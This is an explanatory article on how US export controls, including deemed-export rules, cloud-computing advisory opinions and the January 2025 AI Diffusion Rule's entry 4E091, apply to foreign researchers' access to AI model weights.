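# Export controls and foreign researchers' access to AI model weights

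## How United States export law reaches information and people

United States export controls are rules on which goods, software and technical information may leave the country and who may receive them. Civilian items that also have military uses fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Sharing controlled technical information with a foreigner can count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. For example, an engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a visitor from abroad has exported it under the EAR.

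Between January 2025 and November 2026 the government applied this body of law to artificial intelligence models. BIS put the weights of certain advanced models on its control list, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the entry, and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also ordered the AI developer Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Each step affected the auditors, government evaluators and university researchers who study AI models from outside the companies that make them, because many of those people are not American.

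### Weights, and five levels of access

A large AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights. Training starts with arbitrary values and gradually adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order, explains in a footnote that the weights and the architecture (the plan for combining the numbers) together make up the entire working model. Someone who copies both can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, and can retrain it to remove safeguards the developer trained into it. Developers of closed-weight models therefore keep the weights private.

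An outside researcher may have any of five levels of access to such a model:

1. API access. The researcher sends prompts over a network and reads the answers. The model stays on the developer's machines and the researcher sees none of its weights.
2. Fine-tuning through an interface. The researcher uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the researcher then sends prompts to the copy. Its weights have changed, but only the developer can look at them.
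3. Reading internal activity on the developer's machines. While a model handles a prompt, each of its layers computes long lists of intermediate numbers, known as activations. Researchers record these to learn how the model reached its answer, and sometimes alter them partway through to see what changes.
4. Inspecting weights on site. The researcher works at a terminal under the developer's control, opens the weight files and runs computations on them, and leaves with results only.
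5. Holding a copy. The researcher has the weights on machines of his or her own.

Substantial white-box access, the ability to inspect or alter a model's weights or internal activity, starts at level 3. Someone who can record a model's internal activity may be able to work out its weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input, a list of *n* numbers *x*, by a table of weights *W* to give an output *y* = *Wx*. An outsider who records *n* linearly independent inputs with their outputs can solve for *W* exactly. A developer that lets outsiders read activations therefore has to consider how many they take away.

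### What BIS controls, and how it sorts it

In BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's chapter of definitions, an item is any commodity, software or technology. Software is a collection of programs. Technology is information that someone needs in order to develop, produce or use an item, or to do related work such as installing or repairing it. It can take the form of a blueprint, a formula, a conversation, or something a person learns by looking.

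BIS's *Part 734* defines the scope of the EAR, which apply to all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are, with certain exclusions. An American company's controlled technology is still covered when a copy is stored in a London data center. The regulations also cover some foreign-made items, if they contain enough controlled American content (generally more than 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries) or were made directly with certain American technology. They do not cover arms, nuclear reactor parts or other items that fall exclusively under another agency's export rules.

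Under a note in Part 734, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. AI model weights are not obviously software, because they contain no sequence of instructions, and they are technology only if they are necessary for the development, production or use of some item. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raised this difficulty about the June 2026 order, because the government had not named any such item. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Harvard Law Review cites, regards the weights as the technology itself. The general definitions do not settle whether weights are subject to the EAR, which is one reason a specific entry on the control list made such a difference while it lasted.

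An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. Whether it needs one depends first on the Commerce Control List, whose layout is explained in BIS's *Part 738*. The list has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion). Each has the same five groups: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3E001, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology; the remaining digits indicate the type of control, here national security, and the entry's place in the sequence. The ECCN that BIS created for model weights in January 2025 was 4E091, which placed them under computers and technology.

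Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, most of which correspond to a column in the Commerce Country Chart. The exporter finds the destination's row, and an X where it meets one of those columns means the export needs a license unless it qualifies for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical $10,000 item being exported to Chad. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and the chart has an X for Chad only under national security, which is enough to require a license. One exception covers shipments of up to $5,000, so this shipment doesn't qualify. The exporter then checks the conditions of another exception that the entry allows, and applies for a license only if the shipment doesn't meet them.

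Anything subject to the EAR but not on the control list is designated EAR99. Exporters can send most EAR99 items to most places without a license, though embargoes and BIS's restrictions on particular recipients and uses still apply. BIS can also send one company an "is-informed" letter telling it that a named transaction now needs a license, without adding an entry to the control list. The June 2026 order took this form.

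### Exports, foreign persons and releases

In its basic sense, an export is sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. A reexport is sending the item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in its end use or end user within one foreign country. For example, if a British institute received a controlled file from California, passing it to a university across town would be an in-country transfer, and emailing it to Paris would be a reexport.

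BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if the material is end-to-end encrypted to a sufficient standard, no third party can decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. However, anyone who shares a password or decryption key, knowing that the recipient will obtain controlled technology without the required authorization, needs an authorization comparable to the one for the technology itself.

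Section 734.13 extends the word "export" to releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which BIS calls a deemed export. The statute's own definition of "export", as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 4801. Definitions*, also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. This gives the idea a firmer legal basis than Harvard Law Review suggests when it describes Congress as having apparently ratified it by acquiescence.

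A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" under immigration law, which includes refugees and people with asylum. The term also covers foreign governments and their agencies (including any AI testing institutes they run), international organizations, and companies or other groups that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there.

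Technology or source code is released when a foreign person's "visual or other inspection" reveals it, or when it is exchanged orally or in writing. In a 2016 rule that Harvard Law Review quotes, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. Walking past a locked server therefore releases nothing to a visitor. If weights are technology, they are released to a foreign researcher who opens the weight files at a terminal or takes a copy home. In 2026, lawyers took up the question of whether a model's answer to a prompt can release anything. BIS had earlier advised that cloud computing was a service outside the EAR.

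The rule on release also applies to the person who gains access to the technology. Causing a release "to yourself or another person", for instance with a borrowed password, requires the same authorization as exporting the technology to that person.

Under section 734.13(b), a deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013 but agree with the current text on this point, give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. A release to that person counts as an export to the United Kingdom, even if the person is visiting Germany or the United States. The same is true for an Indian citizen who later acquires British citizenship and keeps their Indian citizenship. Where someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial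 and employment ties.

The same rule applies to laboratories abroad, where the release is called a deemed reexport. If a British laboratory lawfully holds controlled American technology and shows it to a Brazilian colleague, it has in principle reexported the technology to Brazil. BIS exempts several common situations. The laboratory may share the technology with a regular, permanent employee who is a national only of a country in Country Group A:5, a set of close US partners, as long as the release takes place in one of those countries or in the United States. To share it with regular employees of other nationalities, the laboratory needs procedures to prevent diversion and another safeguard, such as a security clearance from the host government. A visiting scholar on a short stay would not meet the employment condition.

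### Object code, published material and fundamental research

The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine executes. A foreign student in Ohio may therefore receive a compiled program that her university could not email to her home country without a license. BIS defines object code as something that a programming system has compiled from source code. Model weights come from training rather than compilation, though they resemble object code in that a computer uses them and people cannot read them. If weights counted as object code, a developer could show them to any foreign national in the United States, and levels 3 and 4 would raise no deemed-export problem there.

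Published material is outside the EAR, except for some encryption software and files for printing firearms. Section 734.7 treats unclassified technology or software as published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in an open library or on a public website. It also covers a manuscript or dataset that its author sends to a journal's reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, intending it to become public if the journal accepts it. A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download and pass on has published them, which removes them from BIS's control. Giving customers access to the model without releasing its weights does not publish the weights, even if there are millions of customers.

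University researchers tend to rely on the exclusion for fundamental research. In section 734.8, BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers normally publish and share widely in their field, and on which they have accepted no limits to protect trade secrets or national security. Technology that arises from the work and that the researchers intend to publish is not subject to the EAR. A note to the section adds that the exclusion does not cover controlled technology that somebody releases to the researchers for the work. A scholar who studies a closed-weight model may therefore share findings with colleagues of any nationality, but the study does not change the controls on the weights that the developer lent for it.

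Contract terms can remove the exclusion for the findings as well. A sponsor may review a paper before publication solely to make sure that it does not inadvertently disclose proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or to protect patent rights if the delay is temporary. If the researchers accept broader restrictions, their results do not count as intended for publication until those restrictions end. An AI company's confidentiality agreement with an outside auditor can easily exceed these limits.

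### A student and a chip recipe

Suppose a doctoral student is studying electrical engineering at an American university. Her supervisor, a US citizen, works with a chip manufacturer that has confidentially supplied the settings for one step in making an advanced chip. The settings fall under 3E001, and the Country Chart requires a license to export them to the student's country. This is an ordinary case. The sample in BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) also involves 3E001 technology and a foreigner on a manufacturing line.

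The manufacturer exports nothing when it sends the file to the supervisor, because neither of them is a foreign person and both are in the United States. The export happens in the laboratory, when the supervisor opens the file on a screen and the student reads it, or when the supervisor explains it to her. None of the exclusions applies. The settings are secret, so they are not published. They came into the laboratory for use in research and did not result from it. The exclusion for teaching covers only catalog courses and their teaching laboratories.

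The university must apply for the license. BIS's *§ 748.4 Basic guidance related to applying for a license* requires the applicant to be the exporter, the party in the United States with authority to determine and control the export. The student cannot apply herself, because the university decides whether to show her the file. If the university is unsure how to classify the settings, it can ask BIS, which commits to answering within 14 days.

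BIS accepts only one foreign person per application, so a visiting team of five would need five applications. The university has to supply the student's passport, visa and any work authorization, along with a résumé that explains every gap in her education or employment. A letter must describe the technology, where she will see it and what she will do with it; "for research purposes" is too vague. The university also submits a technology control plan showing how it will keep the file from other foreign persons. BIS also asks for her place of birth and any other citizenships, although only her most recent citizenship determines the destination.

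BIS weighs the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence, and may consult other departments. BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* requires the government to decide the case or refer it to the President within 90 days of registration. A student on a five-year doctorate can tolerate that wait much more easily than an auditor who has two weeks to examine a model before its launch. BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions. The student must certify in writing that she understands the terms, and the university must report each year on her immigration and employment status. The license lapses if her visa does. The annual report may not apply to a one-time tour or a visit of under a year.

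If nobody applies for a license and the supervisor shows her the file anyway, the release is a violation. ECRA allows a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, and BIS can bar the violator from exporting. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. No customs officer checks what a supervisor shows a student, so in practice the system depends on the university to recognize that showing her the file is an export. As BIS points out, the EAR do not regulate hiring, so the university can keep her on the project and withhold the file until a license comes.

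Her ties to foreign institutions may also matter. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations subject to extra license requirements. If the student were still enrolled at a listed university at home, BIS would treat that as a warning sign calling for extra diligence, but would still treat a release to her as an export to her country of citizenship. However, BIS treats a release to an employee on sabbatical from a listed organization as a transfer to the employer, so it requires a license even if the technology needs none for the employee's country.

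Once the student has a green card, she is no longer a foreign person, so her supervisor can show her the file without a license. If the university already had a license, BIS would no longer require annual reports. Permanent residency in another country would only have changed which country the export counted as going to. The green card doesn't change the controls on the file itself, so if she took it to her home country on a laptop, she would be exporting it in the ordinary sense, as a US citizen would.

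## Before 2025: cloud use was not an export and weights had no category

Before January 2025 the control list had no entry for model weights. Lawyers and companies relied on BIS's older guidance on cloud computing, most of which came from three advisory opinions, letters in which BIS explains how it would apply the EAR to facts an inquirer describes. None of the three concerned AI, but someone who prompts a model through an API is in much the same position as a customer of any other hosted program.

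### The cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In October 2008 an unnamed company asked BIS about its business of renting out computing power. Customers stored data or ran programs on its machines, and the company could not see which applications they ran. Among other things, it wanted to know whether the EAR covered this service, whether it became the exporter of its customers' results, and whether it had to ask about customers' nationality. BIS (2009) answered no to all three because the company was not sending customers any commodity, software or technology, and so there was no item to control.

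BIS reasoned that a customer abroad who downloads results is not the exporter, because an exporter under the EAR must be in the United States. An exporter must also have the authority of a "principal party in interest", meaning someone who gets the main benefit of the transaction. The customer gets that benefit, so the company isn't the exporter either, unless it is acting as the customer's agent.

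Sending a customer controlled software would still be an export, as would sending non-public manuals or advice on how to use the service. American providers also could not knowingly help anyone build chemical or biological weapons, or help build missiles in certain countries. Even for missiles, BIS told the company to consider a customer's location rather than nationality, whereas the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would depend on nationality.

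In January 2011 BIS told a cloud provider that it did not need deemed-export licenses for its foreign network administrators, who could see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS reasoned that a provider that is not an exporter cannot be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this reasoning is backwards, because the word "deemed" means that the law treats a person who shows technology to a foreign national as an exporter even though that person is not one in the ordinary sense.

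The opinion also left open who was responsible if an administrator read a customer's files. Braverman and Wong (2013), in *Cloud Computing*, concluded that only the customer could be responsible, because BIS had cleared the provider and the administrator could not export technology to himself. They advised customers to obtain contractual promises that controlled data would stay on American servers, out of reach of the provider's foreign employees. López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, had warned that no such contract would shift legal responsibility. An AI developer that stores its weights with a cloud company is the customer in this arrangement.

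In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS answered an inquiry about programs whose functions customers use entirely online, without ever downloading the software. BIS concluded that this involves no export of software. The foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes it and returns the results. BIS reached the same conclusion for foreign governments using certain restricted encryption programs, as long as the software stayed on a server in the United States. However, it added without explanation that there "may be export of technology in this context". It may have meant that the results themselves can contain controlled information, such as the design of a listed part.

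DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing that December, thought the opinion "completes the picture" for companies selling hosted software abroad. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called BIS's approach literalist. When a foreigner runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server, BIS sees no export because the code has not crossed a border, even though the user gets everything the program does. The blog also warned that serving a user in Iran this way could still violate Treasury Department sanctions.

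API access to an AI model closely fits the 2014 facts, since the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without receiving the weights. Fine-tuning through an interface fits too, because the developer keeps the altered weights. Access to activations is a harder case, because an outsider who records enough of them may be able to work out some of the weights. Nothing in the opinions supports letting a foreign researcher open or copy the weight files.

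They also gave an industry fairly little to rely on. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that they depend on their particular facts, concentrate on providers and were never meant as a complete set of rules. Still, companies could state the position simply. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), published as BIS narrowed that position in November 2026, remote use was not an export if the foreign user could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

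Officials had begun to worry about this position before 2025, mainly because of chips. From 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could generally still rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. In October 2023 BIS said it was "concerned" about China using rented computing to undermine the rules, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to let BIS regulate remote access, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins.

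### What counted as a release after 2016

In June 2016, BIS (2016) rewrote several of the EAR's basic definitions, including "release". Under the rule, a brief look is not necessarily a release, and potential access is not a release. BIS distinguished an item from the knowledge needed to make it, so a visitor who sees a machine has not necessarily learned how to develop or produce one. Some commenters wanted the regulation to say explicitly that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology to count as a release. BIS declined, saying its intent was already clear.

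The rule also changed the answer to the puzzle about cloud administrators. BIS explained that a person who uses a password to take technology from a database, or hacks into it, causes the release. The person who put the technology there is not responsible unless they conspired in the violation or knew it would happen. An administrator can therefore release technology to himself, even if he doesn't know the files are controlled.

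For AI, this means that a foreign engineer who could open a weight file but never did had received nothing. A developer could also have argued that a glance at the file was harmless. A screenful of numbers from a model with hundreds of billions of them is almost no help in rebuilding it. That argument is much weaker for an auditor who spends two weeks running computations on all the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology.

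The question mattered little in practice before 2025. In the 2016 rulemaking, BIS confirmed that technology subject to the EAR but not described on the control list is EAR99, a category that rarely requires a license. Unpublished weights, if they counted as technology, most plausibly belonged in that category. A British auditor who wanted to inspect an American company's weights in 2024 would thus have needed the company's permission but almost certainly not an export license.

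### Weights become something to guard

The security case for controlling weights began with the risk of theft. In 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research institute RAND, examined how developers could protect the weights of the most advanced models. It described weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, which an attacker with direct access could exploit, and argued that adequate security would require immediate investment if AI advanced quickly.

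Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarizes its main results in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each was for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It also defined five levels of security, with preliminary benchmarks for each. Sella Nevo, another co-author, told VentureBeat that he was mainly concerned about future models, which he thought could plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years.

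Export controls address only part of this problem. A license requirement will not stop a state from breaking into a company's servers, and under the 2016 rule the unwitting victim of a hack is not responsible for the release. Controls work better on transfers that the developer chooses to make, such as sending a copy to a foreign customer or data center. But visits by foreign auditors and scholars are also transfers of this kind, so a control aimed at hostile governments can easily cover them.

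In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a separate agency from BIS, considered the widely available weights of "dual-use foundation models", which are powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared three policies: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict wide availability at that time. In an accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) emphasized that open weights let small companies, researchers and nonprofits build on earlier work.

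NTIA nevertheless wanted the government to monitor the risks. It warned that without better research and monitoring, evidence that would justify restrictions might appear only after models with the dangerous capabilities already existed. Published weights were outside the EAR, and no government could recall copies that people had already downloaded. BIS limited its January 2025 control to closed weights, which developers still held.

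### University routines and a company's weights

American universities had long dealt with deemed exports, mostly in laboratories where foreign students and staff worked near controlled equipment or data. They relied mainly on the fundamental research exclusion, which exempts publishable results from control. In 2016 BIS removed from the regulations a statement that university research is presumed to be fundamental. Eleven commenters asked BIS to keep the statement, and BIS replied that the presumption still existed but that the facts of a project could rebut it. The 2016 definition of fundamental research also applies wherever the research happens, so a company or an independent auditor can qualify if it is free to publish.

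Many control-list entries for equipment cover technology for its "use", which BIS defines as all six of these activities: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. So a foreign student who learns only how to operate an instrument has not received "use" technology, although some entries control one of the activities separately. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that letting a foreign national use controlled equipment can be a deemed export if it meets the "use" threshold. Its other examples of possible deemed exports include lab notes, user manuals and software code.

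For work outside the exclusion, a university can write a technology control plan like the one BIS asks for with a license application. According to the law firm Shipman & Goodwin, employers sponsoring foreign staff for certain visas, such as the H-1B for skilled workers, must also tell the immigration service whether the job requires an export license. The university therefore has to consider, before a new employee starts work, what that person will see.

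These routines were poorly suited to a company's unpublished weights. The fundamental research exclusion does not cover material that a developer lends for the work, and universities had already argued with BIS about such inputs. When BIS proposed a note in the 2016 rule to leave them out of the exclusion, six commenters complained that it arbitrarily narrowed fundamental research. BIS shortened the note but kept the principle. Its earlier regulations had also kept a sponsor's information under the EAR if the sponsor could withhold it from publication, and a developer lending closed weights would almost always insist on that right.

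The "use" rule is not much help either. A student can run a controlled microscope for years without learning how to build one, whereas a scholar with a copy of a model's weights and architecture has the whole working model. In 2016, while discussing descriptions of technical systems, BIS said that whether an owner would readily share technology with competitors is a fairly reliable test of whether it is subject to the EAR. Developers of closed-weight models would not readily share their weights, but the test applies only if weights count as technology.

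A university export officer would normally begin by asking the company for the item's ECCN. Weights had none before 2025, and officers had no published ruling on them to consult. BIS's *Advisory Opinions*, a public list of selected letters, includes the three on cloud computing but none on model weights. An officer who treated the weights as EAR99 would probably have been right but would have had little to cite if someone questioned the decision.

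University safeguards are also designed for material that the university holds. If a scholar inspects weights on the developer's machines, the developer decides what the scholar sees, so the developer would have to apply for any license. A control plan for the university's laboratory would not protect the files. The visa check has a similar gap, because it applies only to people whom an American employer sponsors. An evaluator from a foreign government's AI institute who logged in from London, or came to California for two weeks, would not have needed an employer's petition.

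## January 2025: which model weights the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

On January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which also required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. Exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule and would not enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

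4E091 covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Several notes adjusted this test so that, depending on the case, a developer also had to consider where its training data came from, whether its model had started from an open one, and how good other companies' open models had become.

### Why BIS chose weights, and why it counted operations

BIS reasoned that the architecture of an advanced model is often public or possible to reverse engineer, whereas producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. A hostile government that had everything except the weights would still need those chips, which BIS was already restricting. If it had the weights, it could run the model and more easily remove the safeguards against helping to develop biological or cyber weapons. Anyone who has the weights can also copy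 them and send them abroad instantly. BIS warned that a terrorist group that obtained them even once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

BIS used the number of operations in a model's training to decide whether the model was advanced enough to control. It chose this measure as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, citing evidence that, for a given architecture, more computing generally produces a better model. The measure is also practical because developers set a computing budget before training, so they know early whether a model will exceed the threshold.

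BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation, trained on about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. In BIS's announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that managing the risks also meant considering allies' desire to share in the technology's benefits. The rule therefore included a license exception for most transfers to organizations based in 18 partner destinations.

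### What counted as a parameter and an operation

The entry controlled a model's "parameters", which BIS defined as any values learned during training. The definition covers weights in the narrow sense and biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. The entry set no minimum quantity, so its wording controlled the weights of a single layer in the same way as the full set of weights. BIS put the entry in the technology group, which settled for the time being that weights on the list were technology.

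BIS said the rule placed no new restrictions on access through applications or APIs, so it did not affect a foreign researcher who sent prompts to a model. Activations, like a model's answers, are not values learned during training, so recording them was probably outside 4E091 too, unless the researcher took away enough of them to work out the weights.

"Operations" meant the mathematical operations in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning. Collecting and selecting the data did not count. BIS illustrated the count with a model that has a single layer and no biases:

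1. The layer connects *I* inputs to *O* outputs, so it has *N* = *I* × *O* weights.
2. To process one piece of data, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That takes 2*N* operations.
3. The training program then works backward through the layer to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes another 4*N*.
4. One piece of data therefore costs 6*N* operations, and *D* pieces cost 6*ND*.

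The same formula gives a good estimate for many large language models, where *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

GPT-3 and PaLM were both clearly outside 4E091. OpenAI reported that GPT-3, its closed-weight model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the threshold. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of the threshold.

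OpenAI did not publish the corresponding figures for GPT-4, released in 2023. However, the law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), put the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of January 2025 and concluded that the control would not affect existing models. If so, GPT-4 was also below the threshold. An archive that held only models from before 2025 would probably not have needed a license under 4E091 for any of them.

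Researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, to study how its abilities develop. The entry seems not to have covered a checkpoint saved after 8 × 10^25 operations, even if the full run took 2 × 10^26 and the finished model was covered.

### Models that learn from other models

A developer can train a small model on text written by a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. To prevent developers from using this method to stay under the threshold, BIS added a rule for cases where more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. The developer also had to count the operations the other model had used to generate the data and, if that model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it.

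Suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on private text from a closed model. The closed model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 10^24 to generate the text. The small model's total is then 1.11 × 10^26, so 4E091 controls it. If the text had come from an open-weight model, the total would have been only 2.1 × 10^25. If the company had published the text, it would have counted only the original 2 × 10^25.

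BIS limited how far these totals could grow. Different versions of one model counted as a single source, and if several closed models had generated the data, the developer added the training operations of only the largest. Developers did not have to count the same operation twice. Even so, the small model in the example could fall under the control even though the closed model that generated its training data was below the threshold and might be much more capable. A university given such a model could not have classified it without knowing where its training data came from.

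### Published weights and the rising floor

4E091 did not apply to published weights, which are outside the EAR in any case. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), whether an "open" model counted as published could depend on its license terms. A developer that lets people download weights but forbids them to redistribute them has arguably not published the weights.

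BIS judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time. It said that open weights let small independent groups research safety and let governments and outside researchers assess the models, among other benefits. It also believed that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations. Because the rule excluded open weights, a company could post a controlled model's weights online for everyone without a license, even though it might need one to send the same weights to a single university in Brazil.

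Published models also affected which closed models BIS controlled. Under Note 2 to the entry, the developer first identified the most advanced published model, according to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The developer then estimated how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than that was not controlled.

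This floor made no difference at first. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, had 405 billion parameters, and training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The floor was therefore below the basic threshold of 10^26 operations.

Once open models improved enough, however, the floor would have started to remove older closed models from control. For example, two closed models trained with 1.5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations would both start out under 4E091. If someone then published a model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the first closed model would no longer be controlled. An open model that would take 5 × 10^26 operations to match would remove the second from control too. A retired model gets no further training, so its count stays the same while the floor rises. The note did not require the open model to be American,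 so a Chinese model could have had the same effect.

In explaining the rule, BIS said it would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". However, the note compared training operations, which can give a different answer. Suppose a company used an inefficient early method and spent 3 × 10^26 operations on a model that is now weaker than the best open one. If current published methods could match the open model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the old closed model would still be controlled. Archived models are especially likely to stay controlled this way because training methods improve over time. BIS did provide that better methods should not lower the floor, so they would not bring a model back under control once it had left.

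An exporter could classify its own model using BIS guidance or any technical opinion published by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, it could ask BIS for a classification. The rule did not specify which benchmarks to use or how to combine them. The entry called for an "aggregate" of scores, while the section on classification requests, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), called for an "average".

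### Closed models built on open ones

Companies often download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. Note 1 left such a model outside 4E091 as long as the added training stayed within a limit, which was the higher of two figures. The first was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the second was 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself says 2.5.)

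The wording does not make clear what the 25 percent is a share of. The entry has two notes numbered 2, one defining operations and one setting the floor. Perkins Coie reads the 25 percent as a share of the model's total training, including the added part. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reads it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

Suppose training the most advanced open model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a company then trains it further. The table shows how each reading would apply, with operations in units of 10^25.

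| Added training | New total | Limit: 25% of total | Result | Limit: 25% of best open model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 3.75 | Not controlled | 3 | Not controlled |
| 3.5 | 15.5 | 3.875 | Not controlled | 3 | Controlled |
| 5 | 17 | 4.25 | Controlled | 3 | Controlled |

Perkins Coie reads the limit as rising with the added training, which would let the company add up to a third of the original amount, or 4 × 10^25 operations. On the other reading, the company could add only a quarter, or 3 × 10^25.

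The arithmetic somewhat supports ArentFox Schiff's reading. 4E091 can apply only to a model that has reached 10^26 operations in total, and 25 percent of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. The fixed figure would therefore never matter if the percentage referred to the model's total, but it would matter if the percentage referred to the best open model and that model had taken less than 10^26 operations, as in January 2025. In its conditions for approved data centers, which AGORA reproduces, BIS also measured a similar limit against the original model alone, allowing fine-tuning of a controlled model up to 25 percent of the operations that had gone into that model.

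Few fine-tuning projects would have come near any of these limits. A company fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would have reached 10^26 operations only after adding about 6.2 × 10^25, more than Meta had used to train the model.

### Training abroad and training for foreign customers

The EAR would not normally cover a model that a French company trains in France, because the model is not of US origin. BIS reached such models through a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with certain American technology or equipment. BIS had already used this kind of rule for advanced chips. The new section 734.9(l) treated a group of chips as a factory and the weights as its product. If the chips or servers were subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced computing items, any 4E091 weights that a developer trained on them abroad were also subject to the EAR.

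For example, if the French company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on such chips, sending the weights to a university in Brazil would require an American license. Fine-tuning the model later on other hardware would not remove the requirement. A researcher therefore could not avoid American export law simply by studying a non-American model.

BIS reasoned that weights made abroad with American technology are as dangerous in the wrong hands as weights made in the United States. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) expected few closed-weight models anywhere to fall outside the rule, because most advanced chips depend on American technology somewhere in their production. It called the rule's scope "breathtaking" and doubted whether foreign developers would learn of the requirement or accept it. This is a serious practical objection,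 since BIS relies mainly on exporters to recognize when they need a license, and a company with no business in the United States has much less reason to check whether it needs one.

The rule also affected cloud companies. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that should prompt an exporter to ask questions before going ahead. Red flag 28 applied when a cloud provider helped train a 4E091 model for a customer that was based, or whose ultimate parent company was based, outside the United States and the partner destinations. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to do so.

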